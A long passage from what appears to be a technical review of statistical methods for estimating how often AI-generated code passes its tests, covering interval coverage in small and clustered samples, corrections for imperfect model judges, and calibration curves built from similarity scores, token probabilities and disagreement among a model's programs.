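|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
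| 0.99 | 33.1% | 93.9% | 63.3% | 92.1% |

With a true pass rate of 0.70 and 100 programs, Indeed's smallest setting, the normal interval works as intended and does slightly better than Wilson. With a rate of 0.99 and 40 programs, it contains the true rate only a third of the time. Two thirds of such samples contain no failures, and in those samples both the normal and bootstrap intervals shrink to the single point 1. Indeed's simulations tested one moderate rate with at least 100 inputs, while Bowyer and colleagues averaged over all rates, including those near 0 and 1.

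When 28 of 40 programs pass, a poor choice of method probably lowers the interval's coverage by a percentage point or two, but when a strong coding model passes nearly every test, it could make the interval worthless. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

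### Several programs for each task

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered outcomes, with a separate success rate for each task. They drew d, the parameter that controls how widely these rates spread, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The intraclass correlation then averages about 0.60, so programs for the same task strongly tended to pass or fail together. Intervals based on clustered standard errors fell short of their stated coverage in small samples, as did those from every method that ignored the clusters. Only the Bayesian model with a separate rate for each task achieved the stated coverage at every sample size.

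That model again assumed the distribution that had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tested it with other, fixed overall rates, and it still came close to the stated level. But d in those runs still came from the distribution that the model assumed, so the results don't show how the method performs when tasks are much more alike, or much less alike, than is likely under its prior.

Indeed's simulation of repeated runs was easier for the bootstrap because it had at least 100 inputs and an intraclass correlation of only about 0.025, which made repeated runs on one input almost independent. With five runs per input, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true accuracy between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. The normal approximation did about as well, with coverage of 94.7% at 200 inputs, compared with 95.2% for the bootstrap. Little can be inferred from these results about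 how either method performs with eight tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether to resample the runs within each task as well. In Indeed's tests, the intervals from this *hierarchical bootstrap* contained the true value 98.7% to 99.3% of the time, but they were wider. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) nevertheless recommends the method for agents that operate a computer. Its version resamples the scenarios, then the variations in the environment, then the runs. The paper argues that resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty, because it misses differences in difficulty between scenarios.

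The cost of the extra step depends on how much the tasks differ. With k runs per task and intraclass correlation ρ, resampling the runs as well makes the interval wider by a factor of about

√(1 + (k − 1)(1 − ρ) / (k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)))

For k = 5 and ρ = 0.025, resampling the runs as well as the tasks widens the interval by a factor of 1.31, which matches Indeed's average widths of 0.0776 and 0.0592. For ρ = 0.6 the factor is only 1.05, so resampling the runs does little harm when tasks differ a lot.

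Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran a coverage check based on real generated code. The study measured how often a model auditor flags Python functions written by another model, using 110 faulty programs from 56 problems and 150 correct programs from 143 problems. For the coverage check, Dong simulated outcomes with the same numbers of programs per problem and a within-problem concordance of 0.5, then applied a bootstrap that resamples whole problems.

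At the rates that matter most in the study, such as 16% and 30%, the bootstrap intervals had close to 95% coverage. At a true rate of 3%, coverage was only about 80% with 56 problems and 89% with 143. The same would hold for a pass rate of 97%, since the bootstrap treats passes and failures alike. If the concordance is an intraclass correlation, about 8% of samples from the smaller group contain no flagged program, and the interval then has zero width. Dong therefore reports counts of five or fewer as counts. Dong also tried two methods for intervals on paired differences, but the study uses neither because they covered the true difference only 41.6% and 7.5% of the time instead of 95%.

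*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a possible remedy for collapsed intervals. It adds one artificial cluster to the real ones before resampling, so that some resamples contain it. If the artificial cluster includes both passes and failures, the resampled rates vary even when every real program passes. The Agresti–Coull interval similarly adds passes and failures to a simple sample.

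### Why a majority vote drove coverage to zero

Some evaluators run a model several times on each task and keep only the majority outcome. In Indeed's test of this method with 200 inputs, coverage was 95.3% with two runs per input, 6.7% with three and 0.0% with five.

When each run has a 70% chance of passing, the majority result is a pass 78% of the time with three runs, as calculated earlier, and 84% of the time with five. With three runs, Indeed's intervals extended about 5.4 percentage points to each side of the estimate, too little to reach from 78% down to 70%. Using two runs did not bias the estimate because Indeed broke ties at random, which makes the result equivalent to a single run.

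With five runs per input, coverage fell from 0.4% at 100 inputs to 0.0% at 200 and 400, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The estimate can also be too low. On a task where each program has a 40% chance of passing, the majority result among three programs is a pass only 35% of the time.

### Repeated runs that vary more than expected

*Overdispersion* means that the number of passes in repeated runs varies more than the binomial distribution predicts. A Beta-binomial model allows for this by letting the pass probability vary, as the Bayesian model for clustered tasks does.

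*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, fits such a model to results from a mathematics competition and from Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. It starts from a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Allowing for overdispersion markedly improved the fit. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

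*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether automated analysers can rediscover known security flaws, supports the same conclusion. It compared models by expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts new data. The Beta-binomial version of the Rasch model scored 155.0 points higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21.4.

*HoF-Bench* attributes the difference to correlation between repeated passes. The same pattern could arise if some tasks suit some agents better than ability and difficulty alone predict. Either explanation is a reason to treat the task as the unit of sampling rather than the run.

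*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared simple intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regression on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The cluster bootstrap's point estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

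The true pass rates on the real benchmarks are unknown, so the agent result shows that the estimates are stable, but not how often the intervals contain the true rate. A Bayesian model's estimates are stable partly because the prior limits how much they move when data are scarce. This makes them more accurate if the prior is reasonable, but hides error if it isn't.

### Comparing two models

The difference between two models' rates is harder to estimate from a small sample than a single rate. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models with independent outcomes, the normal interval for the difference again had coverage far below its nominal level in small samples, while the Bayesian interval performed well. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test have guaranteed coverage for the odds ratio, but they were infinitely wide in 43.5% of the samples of 3 and 1.9% of the samples of 100.

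For two models attempting the same tasks, the simulation drew a pair of correlated values for each task from a two-dimensional normal distribution and counted each positive value as a success. The correlation averaged one third, because a task that is difficult for one model is usually difficult for the other. In small samples, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method contained the true value much less often than they should have. In the runs with fixed pass rates, the paired normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two models were equally good, but was less reliable when they were not.

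According to Arawjo, the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that it draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. With more data, fewer candidates fit well, so the interval depends on a small number of them. If this is the cause, drawing more candidates would help.

### Estimates corrected with a judge

Lee et al. and Chen et al. both tested the corrections for an imperfect yes-or-no judge. Lee et al. simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge rated 1,000 items, and they estimated its error rates from another 200 items with known outcomes. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the Rogan–Gladen interval had close to 95% coverage, while an interval based on the judge's raw acceptance rate had coverage near zero at most true rates. The raw rate is correct only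 at a true rate of 0.75, where the judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel.

In a further simulation, the true pass rate was fixed at 0.5 for the test items and varied from 0.25 to 0.75 for the labelled items. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. The errors of the other estimates can be calculated from the judge's error rates. If 75% of the labelled items pass, their average overestimates the test items' pass rate by 0.25. A calibration curve, which applies the labelled items' pass rate at each judge verdict to test items with the same verdict, gives an estimate that is 0.16 too high, and the PPI estimate is 0.10 too high. This simulation has a pure label shift, and a covariate shift would favour the calibration curve instead.

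Lee and colleagues also report that about 200 labelled items, split evenly between passes and failures, are needed for an interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge accepts 30% of an unlimited number of items. They calculated this figure from the interval formula, not from a simulation. With a specificity of 0.7, the corrected rate is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0, so the figure describes a model that never succeeds. The interval is also narrower in this case because the method cuts off the part below zero.

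At a pass rate of 0.7, the same judge and 200 labels give an interval about 0.16 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 takes about 540 labels. Running about 320 randomly chosen programs without using the judge would also give an interval 0.1 wide.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items and treated the outcomes as known for a random subset of 20, 100 or 200 items on average. They varied the true rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, with 1,000 repetitions per combination. The 90% intervals from PPI and PPI++ contained the true rate close to 90% of the time in all settings. The Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it too often when few outcomes were known, and with about 20 known outcomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate was noticeably biased.

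PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With a weak judge, nearly all of that gain comes from ignoring the judge. If the true pass rate is 0.9 and the judge is right 60% of the time on both passes and failures, the judge's errors have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the outcomes. Plain PPI therefore has a standard error about 1.8 times that of an estimate from the labelled outcomes alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge almost no weight, but its interval is less than 1% narrower than one that leaves the judge out.

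Arawjo's simulations led to a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its ratings and the true outcomes is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the batch of 400, the squared correlation is 0.16 even if the calibration curve is exactly right. By this rule, an evaluator with 40 randomly chosen programs should report the pass rate of those programs and leave out the similarity scores.

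### One calibration for two models

Measuring a judge's error rates takes many labelled programs, so a team might measure them on one model's output and reuse them for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated this shortcut for two models whose true accuracies differ by 0.05. When J (the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1) was 0.3 for the first model, the bias of the shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily as J for the second model rose. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the corrected comparison had more bias and lower coverage than a comparison of the judge's raw ratings. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained comparatively stable.

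A small example shows how the comparison can even change sign. Model A passes 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge is right about 65% of A's programs and 75% of B's, whether they pass or fail. It then accepts 56.0% of A's programs and 57.5% of B's. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives

A: (0.560 + 0.65 − 1)/0.30 = 0.70

B: (0.575 + 0.65 − 1)/0.30 = 0.75

Dividing by J increases the misleading gap from 1.5 points to 5, so model B appears 5 points ahead when it is 5 points behind. Collecting more ratings would make this wrong estimate look more certain but would not correct it.

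Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With one judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The shared correction gave a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference in J. An interval that excludes zero is evidence against sharing the calibration, but one that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. This check requires labels for both models, which removes much of the labeling that sharing would save.

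### What the simulations take for granted

None of these simulations combines a similarity score, a fitted logistic curve and a sample of executed programs that depends on which ones could run. Most draw the labelled items at random from the population of interest. They also simplify the judge. Chen and colleagues gave it the same error rates on every item, although a real judge probably makes more mistakes on difficult tasks, and they leave varying error rates to future work.

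A simulation of the full procedure would have to assume how often unexecuted programs pass compared with executed ones at the same score, and that assumption would largely determine the result. In the batch of 400, the curve's estimate of the overall pass rate has a standard error of about 0.09. If executed and unexecuted programs pass equally often at each score, the estimate's 95% interval contains the true pass rate about 95% of the time. If unexecuted programs pass 10 percentage points less often, this coverage falls to about 83%. It is 48% for a difference of 20 points and 15% for 30 points.

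Only outcomes from real programs can show which of these gaps is realistic. A larger sample would not improve coverage. If the batch were four times as large and 160 programs were run in the same way, the standard error would halve, and coverage at a 20-point gap would drop from 48% to about 2%.

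## Benchmark tests of whether code scores predict passing

A calibration curve is more informative when its underlying score better predicts whether a program passes. On a benchmark where researchers have run every program, they can measure how closely the scores are related to the actual outcomes.

### From a correlation to a curve

Most studies report this relation as a correlation r between the score and the outcome. To see what a given r means for the logistic curve, suppose that half the programs pass, and that the scores of passing and failing programs follow two bell curves of equal width. If S is the standard deviation of all the scores, the centres of the two curves lie 2rS apart, and each curve has a variance of S²(1 − r²). By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of passing rise by the distance divided by this variance for each unit of score. For each standard deviation of the score, they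 therefore rise by

2r/(1 − r²)

| Correlation | Pass probability one standard deviation below and above the mean score | AUC | Runs without the score that 40 runs with it are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.59 | 41 |
| 0.40 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.73 | 48 |
| 0.63 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.87 | 66 |

The last column assumes a random sample and many unexecuted programs. The middle row matches the batch of 400. The bottom row is roughly the level Arawjo's rule of thumb requires of a judge.

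### Similarity to a reference solution

The early evidence, from 2021 to 2024, is mostly about scores that measure a program's similarity to a reference solution. The Codex paper found in 2021 that BLEU can rank a wrong program above a correct one, as Naik (2024) recounts in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*. In 2023, the developers of CodeBERTScore reported that it tracked correctness better than the older text-overlap measures.

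Naik tested whether code scores predict passing, using the output of ten models on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (the 164 problems from the Codex paper) and MBPP. Embedding-based scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with passing the tests, as in the top row of the table. At that correlation, adding the scores to 40 random runs would help an evaluator as much as one more run.

The same scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with ease of editing, measured by how few characters someone would have to change to turn the program into the reference. This is not surprising, since both compare the program with the same reference text. A developer who plans to fix the code by hand might still find such a score useful.

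Generated code can match the original code exactly and still fail its tests. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in real Python projects. About half of the completions that passed the tests differed from the original lines. Of those that matched exactly, 6.9% failed, because some tests gave different results depending on network conditions or the order in which they ran. A correct calibration curve for these completions would therefore reach only about 0.93, even for an exact match.

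### Near copies that fail

In *EXECRETRIEVAL*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested a harder case, in which the wrong programs are almost identical to a correct one. They assembled 939 Python tasks, each with one correct program and up to four copies that each contained one planted error, such as a wrong operator or a missing check. They ran every program to confirm that the originals passed and the altered copies failed. They then used embedding models in 23 configurations to score each program's similarity to the task description.

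Without the altered copies, the best model, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a correct program first for 99.3% of the tasks. That share fell to 67.8% with one altered copy per task and to 33.1% with all of them. Choosing at random among the five versions would give 20%. Two other leading models, from Mistral and Qwen, reached only 22.4% and 21.4%.

Across all the embedding models, an altered copy scored at least as high as the correct program in 44.3% of comparisons. The AUC within a task is therefore about 0.56. The type of error made little difference, with rates between 39% and 48% for the six main types. On a subset of the tasks, introducing two to four errors into the same function changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

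An embedding summarizes the whole text, and a correct program and its altered copy share nearly all of their text. Replacing "<" with "<=" adds one character but can make a function fail on every boundary case. For Gemini Embedding 2, the median difference in similarity between the correct program and its highest-scoring altered copy was 0.002, with the altered copy scoring higher.

These scores compare a program with a description. A score that compares it with a reference program would do well on this benchmark, because the correct program could serve as the reference, but a newly generated correct program may look quite different from the reference. When Kapoor and Khan asked Claude models to write wrong programs for an early version of the benchmark, 127 of 400 turned out to be correct, often because the model had solved the task in another way. A reference-based score could easily rank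 such a program below a copy of the reference with one wrong operator.

The planted errors make the benchmark deliberately difficult, and Kapoor and Khan do not estimate how often near copies have to be told apart in practice. But when a batch contains several programs per task from the same model, some seem likely to differ by only a line or two. A similarity score may then be of little help in identifying which programs for a given task pass. It may still help identify which tasks the model tends to solve, and this can improve an estimate of the average pass rate.

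### Judges that approve broken code

A model judge can look for errors instead of measuring resemblance, but it can miss obvious ones. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and two further-trained versions of it answer 421 Python problems 128 times each. Most answers from the trained versions were not valid Python, for reasons Fetanat could not determine. Nearly all the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket or one of the wrong type.

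A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded every answer. Given the problem, a reference solution and the answer, it output a single digit for correct or incorrect. The table compares the original model with the more badly damaged of the two trained versions.

| Measure | Original model | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are valid Python | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Judge approves, one attempt | 84.1% | 68.1% |
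| Judge approves at least one of 128 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Passes tests, one attempt | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Passes tests, at least one of 128 | 44.2% | 28.3% |

For the damaged version, the judge approved 83.4% of the valid answers and 60.6% of the invalid ones. With 128 attempts per problem, one mistaken approval is enough for the judge to count the problem as solved, so the damage is almost undetectable in the score. It is much easier to see in the approval rate for single attempts.

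Fetanat also added an extra bracket to answers from the original model, which lowered the judge's approval rate for them from 84.1% to 60.2%. With 32 attempts per problem and almost every answer broken, the judge approved at least one answer for 91.9% of the problems, although no answer passed the tests.

The judge was probably right about some programs that failed the tests. The MBPP prompts did not mention the function name that the tests call, so a correct program could fail because it used a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12% to 79%. The judge was a 2024 model that replied without written reasoning, and newer judges may well do better.

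Fetanat's figures also show what would happen if an evaluator calibrated the judge on the original model and used the result for the damaged one. Even if no rejected program ever passed, the approved programs from the original model would have to pass at a rate of 0.337/0.841, or about 40%. Applied to the damaged version, this predicts a pass rate of

0.681 × 0.337/0.841 ≈ 0.27

which is more than twice the actual 0.114. If some rejected programs also passed, the prediction would be higher still.

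A syntax check would have prevented this error. Among answers that are valid Python, 33.9% from the original model pass, as do 34.5% from the damaged version. Multiplying 33.9% by the damaged version's share of valid answers predicts a pass rate of 11.2%, which is almost exactly right, without using the judge. This works because a parser can detect this kind of damage. Code that parses but computes the wrong result would need another method.

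Fetanat recommends reporting the share of valid answers next to every judge-based score. An evaluator can also record a known failure for every unexecuted program that does not parse, then fit a curve to the rest. Shahidi and colleagues at Meta calibrate the judge on tested code, which also helps if the new programs fail in ways similar to the tested ones.

### A model's confidence in its own code

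A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word fragment or symbol) it writes. Researchers can multiply or average these probabilities to get a score that needs no reference or judge. They can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

Spiess and colleagues tried all three in 2024 with GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. The raw scores were poor estimates of the chance of passing. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) repeated the test with newer models that reason before they answer, including Qwen3 Coder and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They generated ten programs for each of 5,714 problems from three benchmarks.

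The table gives each study's range of skill scores across models and, for Spiess and colleagues, also across kinds of confidence. A score of zero means the predictions are no better than a constant one.

| Study and task | Outcomes used to fit each curve | Skill of raw confidence | Skill after logistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues, HumanEval | about 131 | −2.39 to 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
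| Spiess and colleagues, MBPP | about 704 | −2.50 to −0.03 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Spiess and colleagues, line completion | about 1,590 | −1.16 to −0.02 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Spiess and colleagues, one-line bug repair | about 96 | −3.39 to 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Campos and colleagues, three benchmarks | not stated | −2.07 to −0.08 | 0.06 to 0.38 |

For a well-calibrated curve, the skill score is about the same as the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. A skill score of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, close to that of the batch of 400. With the best skill score in the table, 0.38, 40 random runs would give an estimate about as precise as 64 runs would without the predictions. But all of these curves were fitted to more outcomes than the 40 in the example, or to an unstated number, and a curve fitted to only 40 would probably do worse.

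Campos and colleagues improved on the plain logistic curve by also using the programming language, the length of the code and its complexity. Their best method corrects the predictions for one group of programs at a time, starting with the group whose predictions are furthest off. It stops when the predictions no longer improve on a separate set of programs. Its skill scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Programming language was the most useful of the three additions and complexity the least. A cruder method, which adjusts each combination of group and confidence level separately, still had negative skill in six of the eight tests.

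The highest of these scores, 0.76, comes from GPT-OSS on a set of competition problems, where the model's failures were mostly answers that contained no code. Code length probably identifies these answers easily, and an evaluator already knows that they fail, so the score is less impressive than it looks. For Qwen3 Coder on the same problems, leaving out answers without code reduced the best method's skill from 0.48 to 0.42, and that of a simple binning method without groups from 0.38 to 0.28.

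The result also depends on which part of the answer the probabilities are averaged over. For Qwen3 Coder, the binning method had a skill of 0.28 when the average covered the whole answer, including the reasoning, and 0.12 when it covered only the code. The written reasoning seems to contain information about correctness that the finished code does not.

Averaging token probabilities can also hide a single improbable token. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models that repaired bugs, fixed security flaws or revised code after a review. They fitted calibration curves on 1,615 to 1,917 examples, depending on the task. Many of the curves based on the average token probability were nearly flat, so they gave almost every revision the same prediction. The lowest token probability worked better, which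 is consistent with the fact that one wrong symbol can break a program.

This study judged revisions without running tests. It counted a revision as correct if it matched the human version, brought the code closer to that version, or satisfied a static analyser, a tool that looks for faults without running the code. The first criterion rejects correct revisions that differ from the human one, and the second can accept revisions that do not work. The result therefore supports trying the lowest token probability as a score, but does not show how well it predicts passing.

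Approximate skill scores can be calculated from the reported Brier scores. CodeLlama-70B's lowest token probability has a skill score of about 0.17 for predicting exact matches in bug repair. The skill score is only about 0.04 for predicting the static analyser's verdict on Llama-3.1-70B's security fixes.

### Disagreement among a model's own programs

If some programs can run but have no tests, the evaluator can have the model write several programs for the same task and compare their outputs. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) define *incoherence* as the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input, and *error* as the probability that one such program gives a wrong output.

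Two programs that disagree cannot both be right. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs on average, their average error rate must be at least 10%. Measuring incoherence doesn't require a reference solution or expected answers, but it does require running the programs, so it can't help with programs that can't run because a package or licence is missing.

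Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs per task for HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the programs on about 1,000 inputs per task, made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. A team with no tests would first have to find or generate suitable starting inputs.

Ranking the models by how many tasks showed any disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass@1, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation against correct solutions. That seems reasonable for ranking models as different as these 16, which range from small open models to Claude 4 Opus. The correlations for individual tasks, which matter more for a calibration curve, averaged only 0.56 and 0.69.

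Incoherence is also a poor estimate of the error. On MBPP it averaged 0.12, which guarantees an average error of at least 0.06, but the actual average error was 0.30. An evaluator would still need executed programs with known outcomes to convert incoherence into a pass rate.

The ten programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made errors and on 66% of such HumanEval tasks. The comparisons missed errors on the other tasks, for instance because the programs shared the same mistake. MBPP tasks with no disagreement still had an average error of 19%. If each task has exactly one correct behaviour, disagreement always means that at least one program is wrong, but two sensible programs can disagree when the description is ambiguous.

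Detection also depends on how the evaluator generates the programs. With GPT-4o, disagreement revealed 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors when there were two programs per task, 72% with ten, and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%. A curve fitted at one setting would therefore be wrong for programs generated at another.

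### Using a curve on other models, languages and tasks

Models with similar average scores can have very different pass rates. In Naik's results for MBPP, CodeGemma and WizardCoder have nearly identical average CodeBERTScores, 0.749 and 0.752, but CodeGemma passes the tests on 49.4% of the problems and WizardCoder on only 1.2%. No single curve for converting this score to a pass rate could be accurate for both. WizardCoder's low rate may be due more to badly formatted answers than to bad programming, but an evaluator who relied on the score would miss either problem.

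Calibration error also varies by programming language. For Qwen3 Coder's Rust programs on one multilingual benchmark, Campos and colleagues report a squared calibration error of 0.25 with a plain logistic curve, which means that predicted and actual pass rates typically differed by about 50 percentage points. The gap was about 23 points for Python. The method that takes groups into account reduced the Rust gap to about 19 points. The small number of programs per language exaggerates all these gaps, but the difference between Rust and Python is large.

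This correction needs executed Rust programs, so an evaluator without a working Rust environment cannot make it.

A curve fitted on one task works on another only if the tasks are alike. Spiess and colleagues fitted curves on each of their two sets of short Python functions and applied them to the other. The average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they applied a curve fitted to total probability on line completion to the function tasks, the skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. The predictions' squared error was then more than twice that of always predicting the true pass rate.

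Length is a likely reason. The total probability is a product over all tokens, so it is usually much smaller for a whole function than for a single line. A curve fitted on single lines would therefore give nearly every function a low estimated chance of passing. GPT-3.5's pass rates also differed, at 33% on the line completions but 65% and 72% on the two function sets.

For code review, Lin, Liu and colleagues fitted their curves on one collection of review comments and tested them on 900 from another. In one test, they used the lowest token probability as the score for CodeLlama-70B's outputs and counted any progress towards the human version as correct. The Brier score was 0.25, while always predicting the test set's own success rate of 72.4% would give 0.20. The skill was therefore about −0.25, despite nearly 2,000 calibration examples.

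Separate curves for groups of similar revisions improved the Brier score to 0.22, which is still worse than the constant prediction. The comparison is also biased towards the separate curves, because the researchers chose the grouping that worked best on the test data. In a further experiment, labels for 20% to 40% of the new collection, or 180 to 360 revisions, were enough to choose the grouping consistently.

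## Studies that hide known outcomes and try to recover the average

A score that predicts individual programs poorly can still lead to the right pass rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Researchers who already have every outcome can test this by hiding most of the outcomes, fitting a curve to the rest, and comparing the estimated average with the true one.

Hiding known outcomes is a demanding test only if the hidden items have a different average from the labelled ones. If the averages are the same, an evaluator could ignore the scores, report the average of the labelled items, and still be right.

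### Chat answers from five systems

Landesberg and Narayan ran a detailed test of this kind on chat answers. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to unnamed models, and had five systems answer each one. Four used Llama 3.3 70B: an ordinary version, a copy with a different random seed, one with a modified system prompt, and one with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The fifth used the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

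GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. A system's average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as its true value, which therefore rests on one model's ratings rather than on test results. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the answers at about a sixteenth of the cost. Landesberg and Narayan then hid most of GPT-5's ratings, typically keeping 5% to 50%, and fitted an isotonic curve from the small model's scores to the ratings they kept.

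The small model's raw scores were useless for estimating a system's true value. Nominal 95% intervals around their average contained the truth in none of 50 runs. The typical error was 0.083, and calibration reduced it to 0.023. How often the intervals around the calibrated estimate contained the truth depended on whether they allowed for error in the curve:

| Answers scored | Answers with a GPT-5 rating | Coverage, curve treated as exact | Coverage, curve refitted and corrected |
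|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 12 | 21% | 93% |
| 250 | about 62 | 43% | 97% |
| 500 | 25 | 28% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 21% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 625 | 52% | 99% |

The last column uses the corrected refitting bootstrap described earlier. Its coverage stayed close to 95% even with about 12 labels, which is encouraging for anyone with a few dozen. However, these figures leave out the misleading system.

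With 1,000 answers and 50 labels, error in the curve made up about 90% of the total variance. Ignoring that share would by itself lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 46%. The measured coverage was 21%, so the uncorrected estimates were probably biased as well.

Landesberg and Narayan also work out how to divide a budget between scores and labels. If c_S and c_Y are the costs of one score and one label, and σ²_eval/n and σ²_cal/m are the variances due to n scored items and m labels, the best ratio is

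m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval)

With 50 labels, the second variance is nine times the first, so σ²_cal/σ²_eval = 9 × 50/1,000 = 0.45. If a score costs a sixteenth as much as a label, the best share of answers to label is about 17%, more than three times the 5% labelled in that run. A similarity score takes almost no computation, so an evaluator should score every program in a batch and use the budget to run code.

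A curve fitted on the ordinary system's answers overestimated the misleading system's average by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The transport audit easily detected this error, and the average residuals of the other three systems were close to zero. Landesberg and Narayan report that the misleading system's rank was still correct, but they advise against stating an absolute value for a system that fails the audit.

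They put the other systems' averages at around 0.75. The curve therefore worked well for systems of similar quality but failed for the one that was clearly different.

### Labelled items with a different success rate

In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared their curve with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses a judge's error rates. They used both methods to estimate how often the first answer won in 9,999 pairs of chat answers. When the labelled pairs were representative, the curve's intervals extended 0.015 to each side of the estimate, compared with 0.136 for Rogan–Gladen, and both methods had coverage of at least 95%. Besides its usual instability, Rogan–Gladen loses information by reducing each score to a yes or a no.

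The result changed when the labelled pairs had a different success rate from the others. The first answer won about 51% of the test pairs. When it won only 30% of the labelled pairs, the curve's estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it won 70%, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007.

Reporting the labelled success rate without a curve would have given errors of 0.21 and 0.19 in these two cases. The curve removed only about a third of the first error and a quarter of the second.

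With representative labels, the typical errors in this experiment were 0.009 for the curve and 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. The curve's bias grew by about 0.7 points for each point of difference between the labelled and unlabelled success rates. If the Rogan–Gladen error stayed the same, the curve would become less accurate than Rogan–Gladen once that difference reached 4 or 5 points. An executed sample could easily differ from the rest of a batch by that much. However, a judge of code may be too weak for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be usable at all.

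### The same test on programs with unit tests

Landesberg and Narayan repeated their main experiment on generated code in an appendix. This appendix is the part of their paper closest to the evaluator's problem. They used 974 programs per system for 257 problems from MBPP and ran every program against its unit tests. GPT-4o mini, the judge, estimated each program's chance of passing.

Landesberg and Narayan derived a calibration curve from the labelled programs of an ordinary GPT-4o system, which had a pass rate of 87.4%, and applied it to four other systems. Two used GPT-4o with different prompts and had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%. The others were GPT-4o mini, at 80.9%, and a system instructed to write faulty code, at 56.0%.

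For the two systems with different prompts, the curve's estimates improved steadily as labels were added, while the judge's raw scores had a typical error of 0.048 throughout. But raw scores are an easy opponent. These two systems pass almost exactly as often as the one that supplied the labels, so an evaluator could also have reported the labelled pass rate and ignored the judge. For labelled programs drawn individually at random, the typical error of that shortcut follows from the usual standard error with the finite-population correction:

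| Labelled programs | Typical error of the curve | Expected error of the labelled pass rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| 97 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 244 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 487 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The curve has a small advantage with 49 labels and none with more. Most of its improvement over the raw scores therefore comes from knowing the ordinary system's pass rate, and little or none comes from how the judge scored individual programs.

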